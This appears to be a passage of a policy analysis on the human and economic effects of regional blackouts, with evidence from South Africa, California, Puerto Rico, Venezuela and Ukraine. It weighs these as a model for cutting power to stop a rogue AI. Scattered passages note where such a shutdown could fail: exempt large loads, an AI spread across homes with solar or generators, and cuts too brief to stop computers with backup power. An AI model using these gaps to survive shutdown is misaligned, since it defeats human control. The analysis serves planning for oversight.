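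The Reserve Bank puts the daily cost far lower, at R204 million for stage 3 and R899 million for stage 6, according to Engineering News' *Blackouts may cost South Africa R899m a day, Reserve Bank says*. A full year at stage 6 would cost about R330 billion at that rate, roughly a quarter of CSIR's lower estimate. Stage 6 cuts twice as much power as stage 3 but costs more than four times as much, presumably because firms can work around short cuts more easily than long ones.

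### How firms adapted

Early in 2023 the South African Reserve Bank expected the cuts to take two percentage points off that year's growth, leaving 0.3 percent. The cuts were the worst on record, but by November its economists expected growth of nearly 1 percent. Khoza, Tshenkeng and colleagues (2024), in *Recent GDP growth outcomes exceed expectations despite record power outages*, attribute the improvement partly to firms that had bought their own generating equipment and learned to work around the schedule. Eskom also helped by burning more fuel in its gas turbines and making fewer cuts during working hours. Some of the improvement came from South Africa's trading partners, which also did better than expected.

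Customers using more than 100 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 11 megawatts, can also apply to stay out of the rotating schedule by reducing their demand when instructed. In the first eight months of 2023, Eskom gave such instructions for 424 hours, while load shedding was in force for about 5,000 hours. A large data center could qualify if it was able to reduce its demand. A system designed to limit economic damage therefore tends to spare the largest loads, which officials trying to stop an AI would want to cut.

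In *Firm Adaptation and Reallocation under Rationing*, Clarke, Eaglin and colleagues (2026) matched hourly outages to card and digital payments from 2021 to 2023. Total daily sales did not change on outage days, but firms of below-average size lost about 11 percent of their revenue and larger ones gained a similar share. The gap was wider when people expected the outage. Customers who expect an outage can plan to shop at a supermarket with a generator, so notice may protect the economy as a whole while hurting small shops more.

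Jobs data also suggest that businesses can absorb mild cuts but not severe ones. UNU-WIDER's *Watts happening to work?* describes a study of labour surveys covering nearly three million people from 2008 to 2023. The study found no link between power cuts and employment at stages 1 and 2, but employment was 1.9 percent lower at stage 3 and almost 6 percent lower at stage 6. Small firms tended to cut hours before they cut staff. Manufacturing suffered most, and *Jobs, investments, and exporting* also found that manufacturers lost jobs, investment and exports.

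### Cape Town as a comparison

The cuts got worse over many years and were usually heavier in summer. Budlender (2024), in *Less load shedding?*, points out that anything else with the same pattern will therefore appear linked to them. His examples are ice cream sales and the success of the national rugby team.

Bhorat and Köhler (2025), in *Watts happening to work?*, used Cape Town's policy of giving its own customers milder power cuts to help separate the effect of the cuts on jobs from South Africa's other economic troubles. The city can do this because it owns a hydroelectric plant that pumps water uphill and releases it when power is short. Eskom supplies other parts of the city directly, and customers there get the full national cuts.

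**Deaths.** Budlender compared deaths among people aged 65 and over in Cape Town with those in a "synthetic" Cape Town, a weighted mix of other districts and cities chosen to match it when everyone had the same cuts. Deaths in the two were close for 18 weeks, then fell in the real city when its milder cuts began. He estimates the milder cuts prevented 547 early deaths between 2015 and 2019, with a range of 94 to 1,002.

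The same method gives an estimate of 2,623 deaths from load shedding itself among the city's older customers from 2014 to 2019, with a range of 452 to 4,805. Budlender thinks the lower end is more likely, and a rough check supports this. The national schedule implies at most about eight days without power per customer over those years. If the city supplied two to three million people, 2,623 deaths would be more than 100 per million person-days without power, several times the highest rate for Texas in 2021. The low figure of 452 gives about 20 to 30, similar to the rates from past blackouts.

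**Crime.** Imelda and Guo (2024), in *Crime in the Dark*, compared 62 police stations on either side of Cape Town's supply boundary. Ten more hours of outages a month led to about eight more crimes per station, an increase of 2.6 percent. Robbery, theft and violent crime rose, with the increase occurring at night. Fraud did not change, and neither did burglary, perhaps because people stayed at home to guard their property.

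Imelda and Guo suggest that published schedules help criminals plan. They cite a study that found no effect on crime from the 2021 Texas power cuts, which nobody could have planned around. But Texas also had icy roads and far less crime to begin with, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of advance notice.

### Who could not adapt

Mosillo found that rich and poor neighbourhoods had equal hours of outages, as the schedule intended, but that poor ones lost more light. In satellite images taken between midnight and 2 a.m., light fell by 35 percent in the richest areas during a cut, and by a further 27 percent or so in poor ones. The gap narrowed when diesel was expensive, which suggests that generators account for part of it. In the least poor neighbourhoods of Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, 23 percent of people had solar panels or generators, compared with 3 percent in poor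 ones. A small home solar system cost at least as much as the median annual income.

The cuts also disrupted public services. Courts ordered the government to secure power for hospitals, schools and police stations, but some hospital generators could not cope with the long cuts at stages 4 and 6, and surgeons had to postpone operations. Budlender describes a three-year-old in Johannesburg who died in 2023 when long outages drained the backup supply for her oxygen machine. Treatment works and pumps also failed, which made sanitation harder.

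*Risk factors threatening the sustainability of crop farming in South Africa* reports that abrupt announcements of power cuts left growers too little time to buy generator fuel, and that the cuts disrupted irrigation and cold storage. The timetable was public years ahead, but Eskom could change the load-shedding stage at short notice.

### California's wildfire shutoffs

California's shutoffs in dry, windy weather resemble a regional cut more closely, because everyone on the affected lines loses power at once, often for days. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, greatly expanded its use of them after its equipment caused the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

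The largest shutoffs came in October 2019. PG&E cut power to about 730,000 customers starting October 9, and to roughly 950,000 customers (well over two million people) starting October 26. Many were without power for two days or more, and some had only just got it back when the next windstorm came. After the wind dropped, crews had to inspect the lines for damage before switching them back on. Officials would similarly have to inspect computers after a cut aimed at an AI.

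Under state guidelines, utilities were already supposed to warn emergency services two to three days ahead and customers one to two days ahead, where possible. In the first big test of these guidelines, PG&E's website failed during the shutoffs. The state regulator later found that the company had given no warning to about 50,000 customers that autumn, or to about 1,100 people enrolled in its programme for customers with medical needs. The regulator set a penalty of $106 million, most of which PG&E had already paid as bill credits.

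Warnings did little for services that had no backup power. On October 28, more than half the mobile phone sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, were out of service. As in other outages, deaths were hard to attribute to the cuts. A man who used oxygen died about 12 minutes after his power went off, and the coroner found that he had died of heart disease.

Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the first October shutoff could cost up to $2.5 billion. That is nearly $700 per person per day, compared with $100 to $250 in other blackouts, assuming 730,000 customers lost power for two days and each customer represents 2.5 people. The actual cost was probably lower, because Wara used Berkeley Lab's calculator, which was designed for shorter outages.

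The regulator then tightened its rules. Utilities must try to restore power within 24 hours of the danger passing, open centres where people can charge devices, and do more to reach customers with medical needs. Phone companies must have 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of fire. PG&E gave batteries to some customers with medical needs and installed switches that let it cut off smaller areas. It made no shutoffs in 2022, partly because the weather was milder.

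Southern California Edison's experience in January 2025 shows how hard it is to decide which lines to leave on. The company had switched off local lines near Eaton Canyon, but its large transmission lines there were still live when a fire began that destroyed much of Altadena. In September 2025 the federal government sued the company, alleging that its equipment had started the fire. An official who left a few feeders on during a cut aimed at an AI would take a similar risk.

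### A first cut and a later one

Few of these gains would be available in a first, sudden cut. South Africa's rooftop solar capacity took two years to grow by 163 percent. In October 2019, PG&E had written guidelines and days of warning and still failed to reach tens of thousands of people. South African households also got their power back every few hours, in time to recharge batteries and cool the refrigerator, so even those who had fully adapted to two-hour cuts would be unprepared for the second day of a five-day cut.

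Officials could provide some of the benefits of notice without announcing a date. They could give batteries to people on ventilators and install backup power at phone masts years beforehand, and neither step would let an AI know when to move. Businesses would gain less, because they need to know when the cut will come to shift work to another day or site.

Repeated cuts would also lead more homes to get backup power, which could keep an AI running. Suppose an AI runs on 12 small computers in different homes, and each home independently has the same chance of owning solar panels or a generator. If that chance is 3 percent, the ownership rate in Gauteng's poor neighbourhoods, the probability that none of the 12 homes has backup is 0.97^12, or 69 percent. If it is 23 percent, the rate in the least poor neighbourhoods, the probability falls to 4 percent. Some generators would soon run out of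 fuel, but solar panels with a battery could keep a computer running for part of every day.

Large sites would adapt too. The Atlanta computing hall can do without backup only because its local grid is reliable. In South Africa in 2023, the average customer had power only about 82 percent of the time, and no company would build such a hall there without backup. A government that cut power often, or was widely expected to, would give developers a reason to install generators at sites that a utility can now shut down immediately by cutting power.

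## Field reports from weeks without power: Puerto Rico, Venezuela and Ukraine

South Africa's rotating cuts usually left people enough time to recharge a battery and cook a meal before the next one. Millions of people have gone without power for months in Puerto Rico and for days at a time in Venezuela and Ukraine. These longer outages are better evidence of which services fail first, how soon people run out of reserves and what helps them cope than of the total cost of a deliberate cut, because a hurricane, a neglected grid and a war caused them.

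### Puerto Rico's eleven-month recovery

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had damaged the island's grid. All 3.3 million residents lost power, according to *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

For three months, officials published how much electricity the power plants were producing but not how many customers were receiving it. In late December they reported that 55 percent of customers had power, although generation had recovered to nearly 70 percent of its earlier level, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *About half of Puerto Rico has power months after Maria*. The figures for the following months come mostly from GAO.

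| Date | Customers with power |
|---|---|
| Late December 2017 | 55 percent |
| January 31, 2018 | 71 percent |
| February 28 | 88 percent |
| March 31 | 95 percent |
| April 30 | 98 percent |
| May 31 | 99.3 percent |
| August 14 | Everyone whose building could safely receive it |

Crews reconnected about 260,000 customers in February. Reconnecting the last 5 percent, about 70,000 customers, took another four and a half months. Hoyos (2018) reports in *Nearly 1 year after Hurricane Maria, 100 percent of customers have power* that the final two customers were families in the mountains near Ponce.

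The Harvard survey found an average of 84 days without power in Puerto Rico in 2017. Adding up the daily share of customers still waiting in 2018 gives about 20 more days, for a total of roughly three and a half months. That is about 250 times the average wait in Spain in 2025.

### Water, phones and hospitals in Puerto Rico

*Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* reports that 85 percent of the island's 1,600 mobile phone towers were out of service at the start of the blackout, though wind damage caused some of these failures.

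Water often came back only when electricity did, because many areas depend on electric pumps. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* draws on interviews in ten communities. In five, people had gone more than three months without tap water. Some pumps ran on diesel, and the water stopped whenever the fuel ran out. In one community, the town centre had electricity and water by November, while outlying districts that needed pumps waited until February. Rural residents interviewed for *Y no quedó nada, nada de la casa, todo salió volando* said the worst part of losing power was losing drinking water.

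Hospitals had generators, but generators are a poor substitute for the grid over many weeks. A month after the storm, only nine of 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. San Jorge Children's Hospital ran out of diesel several times a week. Even with fuel, its generators could not supply the lighting, refrigeration, operating rooms and air conditioning at the same time.

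The US Army Corps of Engineers installed more than 2,300 emergency generators at hospitals, relief centres and other public sites, and more than 700 were still in use the following May. The Corps's previous record was 310, after Hurricane Katrina.

*Social media usage reveals recovery of small businesses after natural hazard events* estimates that the hurricane closed small businesses in San Juan, the capital, for 104 days, based on how often they posted online. That is about as long as the average household waited for power. But cities generally got electricity back before the countryside, so damaged premises and a lack of customers probably kept some shops closed after power returned.

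About 130,000 people, almost 4 percent of the population, left for the mainland within a year, according to *Spiritual and Emotional Care Among Clergy as First Responder–Victims in Puerto Rico*. Many had lost homes or jobs, and Puerto Rico's population had been shrinking for more than a decade, so the blackout was only part of the reason people left.

### Why rebuilding took so long

The storm destroyed high-voltage lines that usually survive weaker hurricanes. The damage was worse because the island's utility, PREPA, was about $9 billion in debt and had stopped trimming trees near its lines.

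Help also came late. American utilities routinely lend one another repair crews after storms, but PREPA did not formally ask for them until October 31, about six weeks after Maria. The utilities sent most of their extra crews and equipment in January. The federal government had put the Army Corps in charge of the federal repair work, but the Corps had never led a large grid repair after a domestic disaster and had no contract ready for one. A rival bidder's legal challenge then delayed its efforts to hire more line workers.

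Shortages of materials also slowed repairs. Texas and Florida were rebuilding after hurricanes that season too, Puerto Rico had almost no stockpile, and some of its equipment was not standard on the mainland. The utility in the nearby US Virgin Islands had far fewer miles of line to repair, and it reconnected everyone it safely could in about five months, although the storms had damaged over 90 percent of above-ground lines there.

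An orderly power cut would avoid nearly all of this repair work. The weak planning by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, is more relevant to a deliberate blackout. FEMA had plans for hurricanes but still underestimated what one in Puerto Rico would require, and nobody has published a plan for supplying a region that the government has blacked out.

GAO reported that federal agencies provided about $3.9 billion to help restore service. Almost a decade later, millions of Puerto Ricans still have rolling blackouts, according to GAO's *El Apagón—The Blackout* (2026).

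### Venezuela's failed restarts in March 2019

Most of Venezuela lost power on the afternoon of March 7, 2019. The country gets most of its electricity from the Guri dam in the southeast, hundreds of miles from Caracas and even farther from Maracaibo, the second-largest city. Many power plants closer to those cities no longer worked, so operators had to restore power outward from Guri along very long lines.

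President Nicolás Maduro said Venezuela's grid collapsed a second time on March 9, after nearly 70 percent of the country had been reconnected. Most of the country had power again about a week after the first failure, but another national blackout began on March 25.

Maduro blamed the United States for the first blackout, as WLRN's *'Living In A Humanitarian Crisis'* (2019) reports. The opposition blamed years of incompetence, according to Michigan Public (2019), and some engineers suspected a brush fire under a transmission line. Neither side had evidence as detailed as that from the investigations in North America and Spain. Poor maintenance would explain why the grid kept failing, whatever started the first collapse.

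Zulia, the state that includes Maracaibo, had the longest outages. Its electricity had to cross the whole country, so power was restored there last. Residents went without power for 18 to 20 hours a day until April, according to Amnesty International's *Punished Zulia Lives in Dark Agony* (2019). Amnesty International also found that some residents reported eight days with no power at all after the second blackout.

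### Deaths in Venezuelan hospitals

Some hospitals kept their sickest patients alive with generators, but many had no power, according to the Associated Press' *Venezuelan hospitals struggle to tend patients without power* (2019). Caracas Chronicles' *Darkness Remains, Sick Children Wait* (2019) reports that one of two generators at Caracas University Hospital broke down and that many doctors and nurses were stuck at home without transport. The remaining staff had no water for the toilets.

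A blackout can also harm patients when a hospital has enough power for ventilators but not for diagnostic equipment. Salas (2019), in *VENEZUELA*, describes Yamilex Álvarez, who was in an induced coma in Maracaibo after surgery for a brain tumour. Doctors were about to remove her breathing tube on March 25 when the power failed. Without the scanner to check her progress, they left the tube in, and she developed bleeding in her lungs. She survived, so a count of deaths would miss her injury.

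The counts of hospital deaths come mainly from doctors' and patients' groups. By March 11, reports put the total at 15 or more. By March 13, the Venezuelan organisation Doctors for Health had counted at least 21 deaths in public hospitals, according to MercoPress' *Lack of water and power collapses Venezuelan public hospitals* (2019). It later counted at least 46 for the first blackout and six for the second, according to NBC News' *Venezuela's hospitals see rising death toll from blackouts*.

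Venezuela's government disputed this account, and the health minister said hospitals had been prepared, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Why We Should Be More Concerned than Ever* (2019). Poor communications delayed the count. WBUR (2019) reported that an estimated 80 percent of the country had no internet and that many of the units treating its about 10,000 dialysis patients had shut down.

Even 46 deaths is probably far too low for the whole country. If 25 million people lost power for an average of three days, that would be 75 million person-days. At Spain's rate of nine excess deaths per million person-days, nearly 700 people would have died. The comparison is rough, but Venezuelan hospitals were in much worse condition than Spanish ones, and the count of 46 excludes anyone who died at home.

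### Thirst and looting

Pumps stopped, water ran short within days, and people searched for it in rivers, streams and even sewers, according to an article excerpted in Hot Air's *What would happen in an apocalyptic blackout?* (2019). Cash was scarce after years of hyperinflation, so shops relied on card payments, which stopped working in the blackout. Often, only people with US dollars could still buy food.

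In Maracaibo, looting broke out on about the fourth day of the blackout. The local business federation counted more than 500 looted businesses, including supermarkets, warehouses and a hotel. The federation represents the victims and had an interest in showing how bad the damage was, but journalists also documented whole shopping centres stripped of goods. Other Venezuelan cities had protests and some looting, though much less than Maracaibo.

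By March, Maracaibo's residents had lived through years of power cuts and shortages of food, medicine and fuel, and many had little stored at home. The security forces were also slow to respond. The looting there after four days is therefore weak evidence that looting would start as quickly in a better-supplied city, but it does show that a long blackout can cause disorder.

### The loss of power in Caracas in January 2026

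Parts of Caracas lost power again on January 3, 2026, when US forces captured Maduro. President Trump said the US had used its expertise to turn off most of the city's lights. US officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack had cut power to most residents for a few minutes, and that some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours. Venezuelan officials said strikes had damaged substations, which might explain the longer outages.

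If the US officials are right, a government deliberately cut power to much of a foreign capital for a purpose unrelated to the grid, and most of the power came back almost at once. Such precision would be useful against an AI at a known site. But a cut of a few minutes would stop only computers without backup power, and we can learn little from it about how people would cope with an outage lasting days.

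### Ukraine's shrinking power supply

Russia began its campaign against Ukraine's grid in October 2022. At first it mainly attacked high-voltage substations, according to *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026). From the second winter it also attacked power plants, which take longer to repair. In the winter of 2025–26 it concentrated on big cities and their heating.

The worst single day came early, on November 23, 2022, when a missile attack blacked out most of Ukraine and all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control disconnected from the grid. Kyiv also lost running water. Operators reconnected much of the country within about a day, and the grid has never stayed down for a week the way Venezuela's did.

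Ukraine's main problem since then has been a lack of generation. The first four figures below come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the last from Stubbe and colleagues. Their definitions differ slightly, so the figures show a trend but are not exactly comparable.

| Time | Available capacity, in gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | 38 |
| After the first year of war | 19 |
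| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | 15 |
| Winter of 2025–26, conventional plants only | 10.5 to 12 |

Ukraine's peak demand in cold weather was about 18 gigawatts last winter. Even with imports at their maximum of roughly 2 gigawatts, the country would have been 4 to 5.5 gigawatts short on an evening with little wind. If the utilities had shared a shortage of that size equally among all customers around the clock, each would have lost power for five to seven hours a day. The actual average outage reached almost 12 hours per customer on February 8, 2026.

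Part of the difference arises because only some customers share the rotating outages. If half of demand were on protected feeders, everyone else would lose power for twice as long, or 11 to 15 hours. Damaged local lines also cut off some people regardless of the national supply. Bottlenecks inside Ukraine kept power imported in the west from reaching the east, where outages were usually longer.

### Scheduled and emergency outages

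Ukrainian utilities divide customers into six groups and publish a timetable for each. On December 5, 2026, between half a group and three groups were scheduled to be without power at any moment in most regions, according to Укрінформ's *Від 0,5 до 3 черг* (2026). With three of the six groups off, a household loses power for 12 hours a day. In late November, some regions had cuts of up to 16 hours, the grid operator told LB.ua (*Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування*, 2026).

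The timetable works only while operators can predict how much power they will have. After an attack they may have to cut demand at once, and they suspend the timetable until supply steadies. When a local line fails, the buildings it serves stay dark until a crew repairs it, even during hours when they are scheduled to have power.

*A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (Harasym, 2026) analysed a reader survey of 170 Kyiv residents, conducted between November 6 and 12. In the previous week, two-thirds had gone more than 12 hours in a row without power, and a quarter had gone 20 hours or more. For 57 percent, the power went on and off at times that didn't match the schedule. The people with the worst outages were probably the most likely to answer, so these shares may not hold for the whole city.

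One resident described sleeping only four hours a night so they could wash, do laundry, charge devices and fill water containers while the power was on. South African firms and households adapted partly because they could plan around the outage schedule. Kyiv residents have much more practice with outages, but many can no longer plan around them.

Repairs in Ukraine have also become harder. In one week of November 2026, Russian strikes damaged ten of the energy company DTEK's facilities around Kyiv and cut power to more than 203,000 families there, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026). Almost 700,000 families were without power nationwide. Repairs were taking four days, and only a third of Ukraine's transformers had protective shielding.

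### Heating, water and telephones

Most urban households in Ukraine get heat as hot water piped from a central plant. A power cut can stop the pumps even when the plant still has fuel. In severe cold, water standing in the pipes can freeze and burst them, so utilities may have to drain a building's pipes and refill them before the heat can return.

Russia attacked electricity facilities at least 423 times and heating facilities at least 74 times between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the UN's human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine. *UN details humanitarian toll of strikes on Ukrainian power industry* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of people lost their heating in the coldest winter since 2010. Temperatures in Kyiv fell to −20°C. The city's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, urged people to leave for a while if they could, and said about 600,000 did.

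The failures depended heavily on how each district got its power and heat. Troieshchyna, a Kyiv district of 260,000 people, relies on one high-voltage substation and one heating plant, and was among the hardest places to keep warm. Across the river, many buildings get heat from small local boiler houses, which held up better when the large plants came under attack.

By December 2, 2026, Kyiv's heating and water systems were working normally, but electricity was still short, according to УНН's *В Киеве стабилизировали ситуацию с отоплением и водой, но с электричеством сложнее* (2026). Officials had opened public warming points in five districts. Ukraine has run thousands of them since late 2022, offering heat, hot drinks, phone charging and often satellite internet. HRMMU's *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter* (2026) describes UN monitors' visits to warming tents in the hardest-hit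 areas last winter.

Mobile phones keep working in a blackout only while the masts have backup power. Ukrainian operators let customers use one another's networks in an emergency, and they have added batteries and generators to many masts. Coverage still weakens in a long outage, because the batteries need several hours of grid power to recharge. They can recharge between rotating cuts, but could not do so during a continuous regional cut.

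### Generators, batteries and imports

Ukraine imported more than €2.5 billion of battery storage between the invasion and September 2025, and spent even more on generators and engines. Stubbe and colleagues describe how cities used such equipment. In Zaporizhzhia, small gas-fired units let the large heating plants run without the grid. Cherkasy gave its critical services their own power line and got through the winter relatively well.

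In a regional cut, a line like Cherkasy's would let operators keep hospitals and waterworks running while switching off everything around them, but building such lines takes much longer than an AI emergency would allow.

On January 14, 2026, a site run by the water utility in Mykolaiv, Ukraine, kept its pumps running through a 12-hour blackout with solar panels and a 205-kilowatt-hour battery. Over 11 days that month, the panels produced 344 kilowatt-hours, about 17 percent of what the site used. At that rate of use, about 184 kilowatt-hours a day, a full battery would last around 27 hours alone, or about 32 with the panels' winter output. The site could handle a long daily cut indefinitely, but a continuous five-day cut would drain the battery on the second day.

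Households have also relied on shared equipment. In February 2026, apartment owners' associations in the Kyiv region submitted more than 1,150 applications for a new subsidy, mostly to buy batteries and inverters. The government paid 400 buildings in the first month. The full pilot budget would buy an estimated 40 to 45 megawatts of backup power, which is useful for lifts and pumps but less than 1 percent of the national shortage.

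Imports have helped far more. On January 17, 2026, Ukraine raised the maximum price on its electricity market, and average imports rose from 775 to more than 1,700 megawatts. The increase is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Colder weather and new damage also raised demand for imports, so the higher price limit may explain only part of the increase, but officials could make that change in a day.

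Imports can't close Ukraine's electricity gap. Shakhova (2026) reports in *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid* that the country has stopped exporting electricity and relies increasingly on its neighbours. The Ukrainian research group DiXi expects 11 to 12 percent of demand to go unmet this winter even without major new strikes, with a shortage of up to 6.7 gigawatts at peak hours, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026).

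Such forecasts can be too pessimistic. In September 2024 the IEA warned that Ukraine's power shortage could reach 6 gigawatts that winter. DiXi Group later found that the country had avoided widespread and regular cuts because it had more than 15 gigawatts available when the heating season began.

### Separating the blackouts from the war

Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 29 percent in 2022, but most of the fall came before the first big attack on the grid in October. The economy grew by more than 5 percent in 2023, despite severe power cuts early in the year. The invasion did far more economic damage than the blackouts. But growth would probably have been faster without the blackouts, and companies spent money on generators that they would otherwise have spent on something else.

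The health effects are harder to isolate. HRMMU's latest six-monthly report documented 1,272 civilians killed and 6,871 injured, mostly by weapons. That count would not include an old man who died of a heart attack in an unheated flat. Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, said the loss of heat and power had affected health and safety, particularly for older people, people with disabilities and families with children (UN News, 2026). To estimate excess deaths, a study would have to separate the effects of cold and blackouts from those of injuries, stress, damaged hospitals and the departure of millions of people, and no published study has done this convincingly.

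Power cuts have also led people to leave Ukraine. UN Geneva's *Russian attacks on Ukraine energy set to push 500,000 people out* (2024) reports that UN monitors predicted in 2024 that the cuts would drive another 500,000 people out of the country. More refugees did cite blackouts as a reason for leaving that summer, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Blackouts caused by Russian attacks driving Ukrainians abroad, UN monitor says*. But people who leave because of blackouts are usually also fleeing missiles.

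### The order in which services fail

The table below combines these three cases with the blackouts in Spain and Texas. The times are approximate, and good backup can move any service several rows down.

| Time without power | What tends to fail | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Lifts, traffic lights, electric trains, water on upper floors | They have no stored energy |
| Within hours | Home medical devices, many phone masts, card payments, some heating | Small batteries run out and pumps stop |
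| One to three days | Refrigerated food, fuel sales, some hospital generators | Food warms up, filling stations can't pump, and machines break down |
| Three to seven days | Water reserves, dialysis, hospital staffing, sometimes public order | Supplies run out and people can't travel |
| Weeks | Generators that people built for short use, care for long-term illness, small businesses | Maintenance, medicine and money run short |
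| Months | The local population itself | People leave |

Water deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. Residents in all three places described losing it as one of the worst effects, and hospitals can't run dialysis or flush toilets without it. Water is also one of the easier services to protect, because a waterworks is a known site with steady demand, and one generator there can serve thousands of homes.

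### Collapse or adaptation

Puerto Rico, Venezuela and Ukraine differed in ways that help to test two common claims, that society would collapse within days of losing electricity and that people adapt.

| | Puerto Rico | Venezuela | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical outage | Continuous, for months | Continuous, for days, then repeated | Several hours to a day, over several winters |
| Damage to equipment | Severe | Mostly long neglect | Severe and renewed by each attack |
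| Fuel | Available but hard to deliver | Scarce in places, despite large oil reserves | Steady imports |
| Season | Hot and wet | Hot | Freezing |
| Government | Bankrupt utility with federal support | Economic collapse and a disputed presidency | Functioning, with experienced repair crews |
| Outside help | Large but slow | Small and late | Large and continuous |

The first claim fits what happened to services much better than how people behaved. Phones, water and hospitals failed within days in Puerto Rico and Venezuela. But Puerto Ricans lived through months without power without a breakdown like the one in Maracaibo, and Ukrainian cities have stayed orderly through repeated outages in far worse weather. The length of the outage alone can't explain the looting in Maracaibo. Hunger, hyperinflation and a weak state probably mattered more.

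Most people adapt to long blackouts, but saying so can obscure what happened to the rest. Puerto Rico's official toll of 2,975 deaths includes many people who never had the chance to adapt. Those who moved to Florida adapted in a sense, but the island lost them as residents. In Ukraine, nearly everyone who adapted had some electricity most days and had years to buy equipment.

How people react to a blackout may also depend heavily on whom they blame. Ukrainians know that Russia is attacking their grid, although Harasym's respondents were also angry with DTEK for giving them poor information. In Caracas, people blocked streets in protest while their leaders argued about the cause. A government that blacked out its own city to stop an AI might be in a position closer to Maduro's than to Ukraine's. It would be responsible for the hardship, and it would have to convince residents that a threat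 they couldn't see was real while most of their phones and televisions were off.

### Help from outside

All three places had help from outside the blacked-out area. Puerto Rico received generators, crews and billions of dollars from the mainland. Ukraine imports electricity, fuel and equipment from the rest of Europe. Venezuela got much less, but power from the southeast eventually reached the other regions, and the Red Cross delivered hospital generators that April. None of these cases shows how people would manage if the outage also hit everyone who might have helped them.

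If only one region lost power, plenty of help would be nearby, but it might arrive too late. The Army Corps took about eight months to install its 2,300 generators in Puerto Rico. Most other places can be reached by road, which would make delivery easier, but a five-day cut could end before many generators were running. Officials would have to put generators at waterworks, clinics and nursing homes before the cut.

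Officials cutting power to stop an AI would also have to prevent some help that would be welcome after a hurricane, such as a neighbour bringing in a generator or a can of diesel, because it might keep one of the AI's computers running. They could keep a list of the generators they had installed themselves, but in a region like Kyiv, where thousands of buildings and shops have bought their own, they would have no practical way to check the rest.
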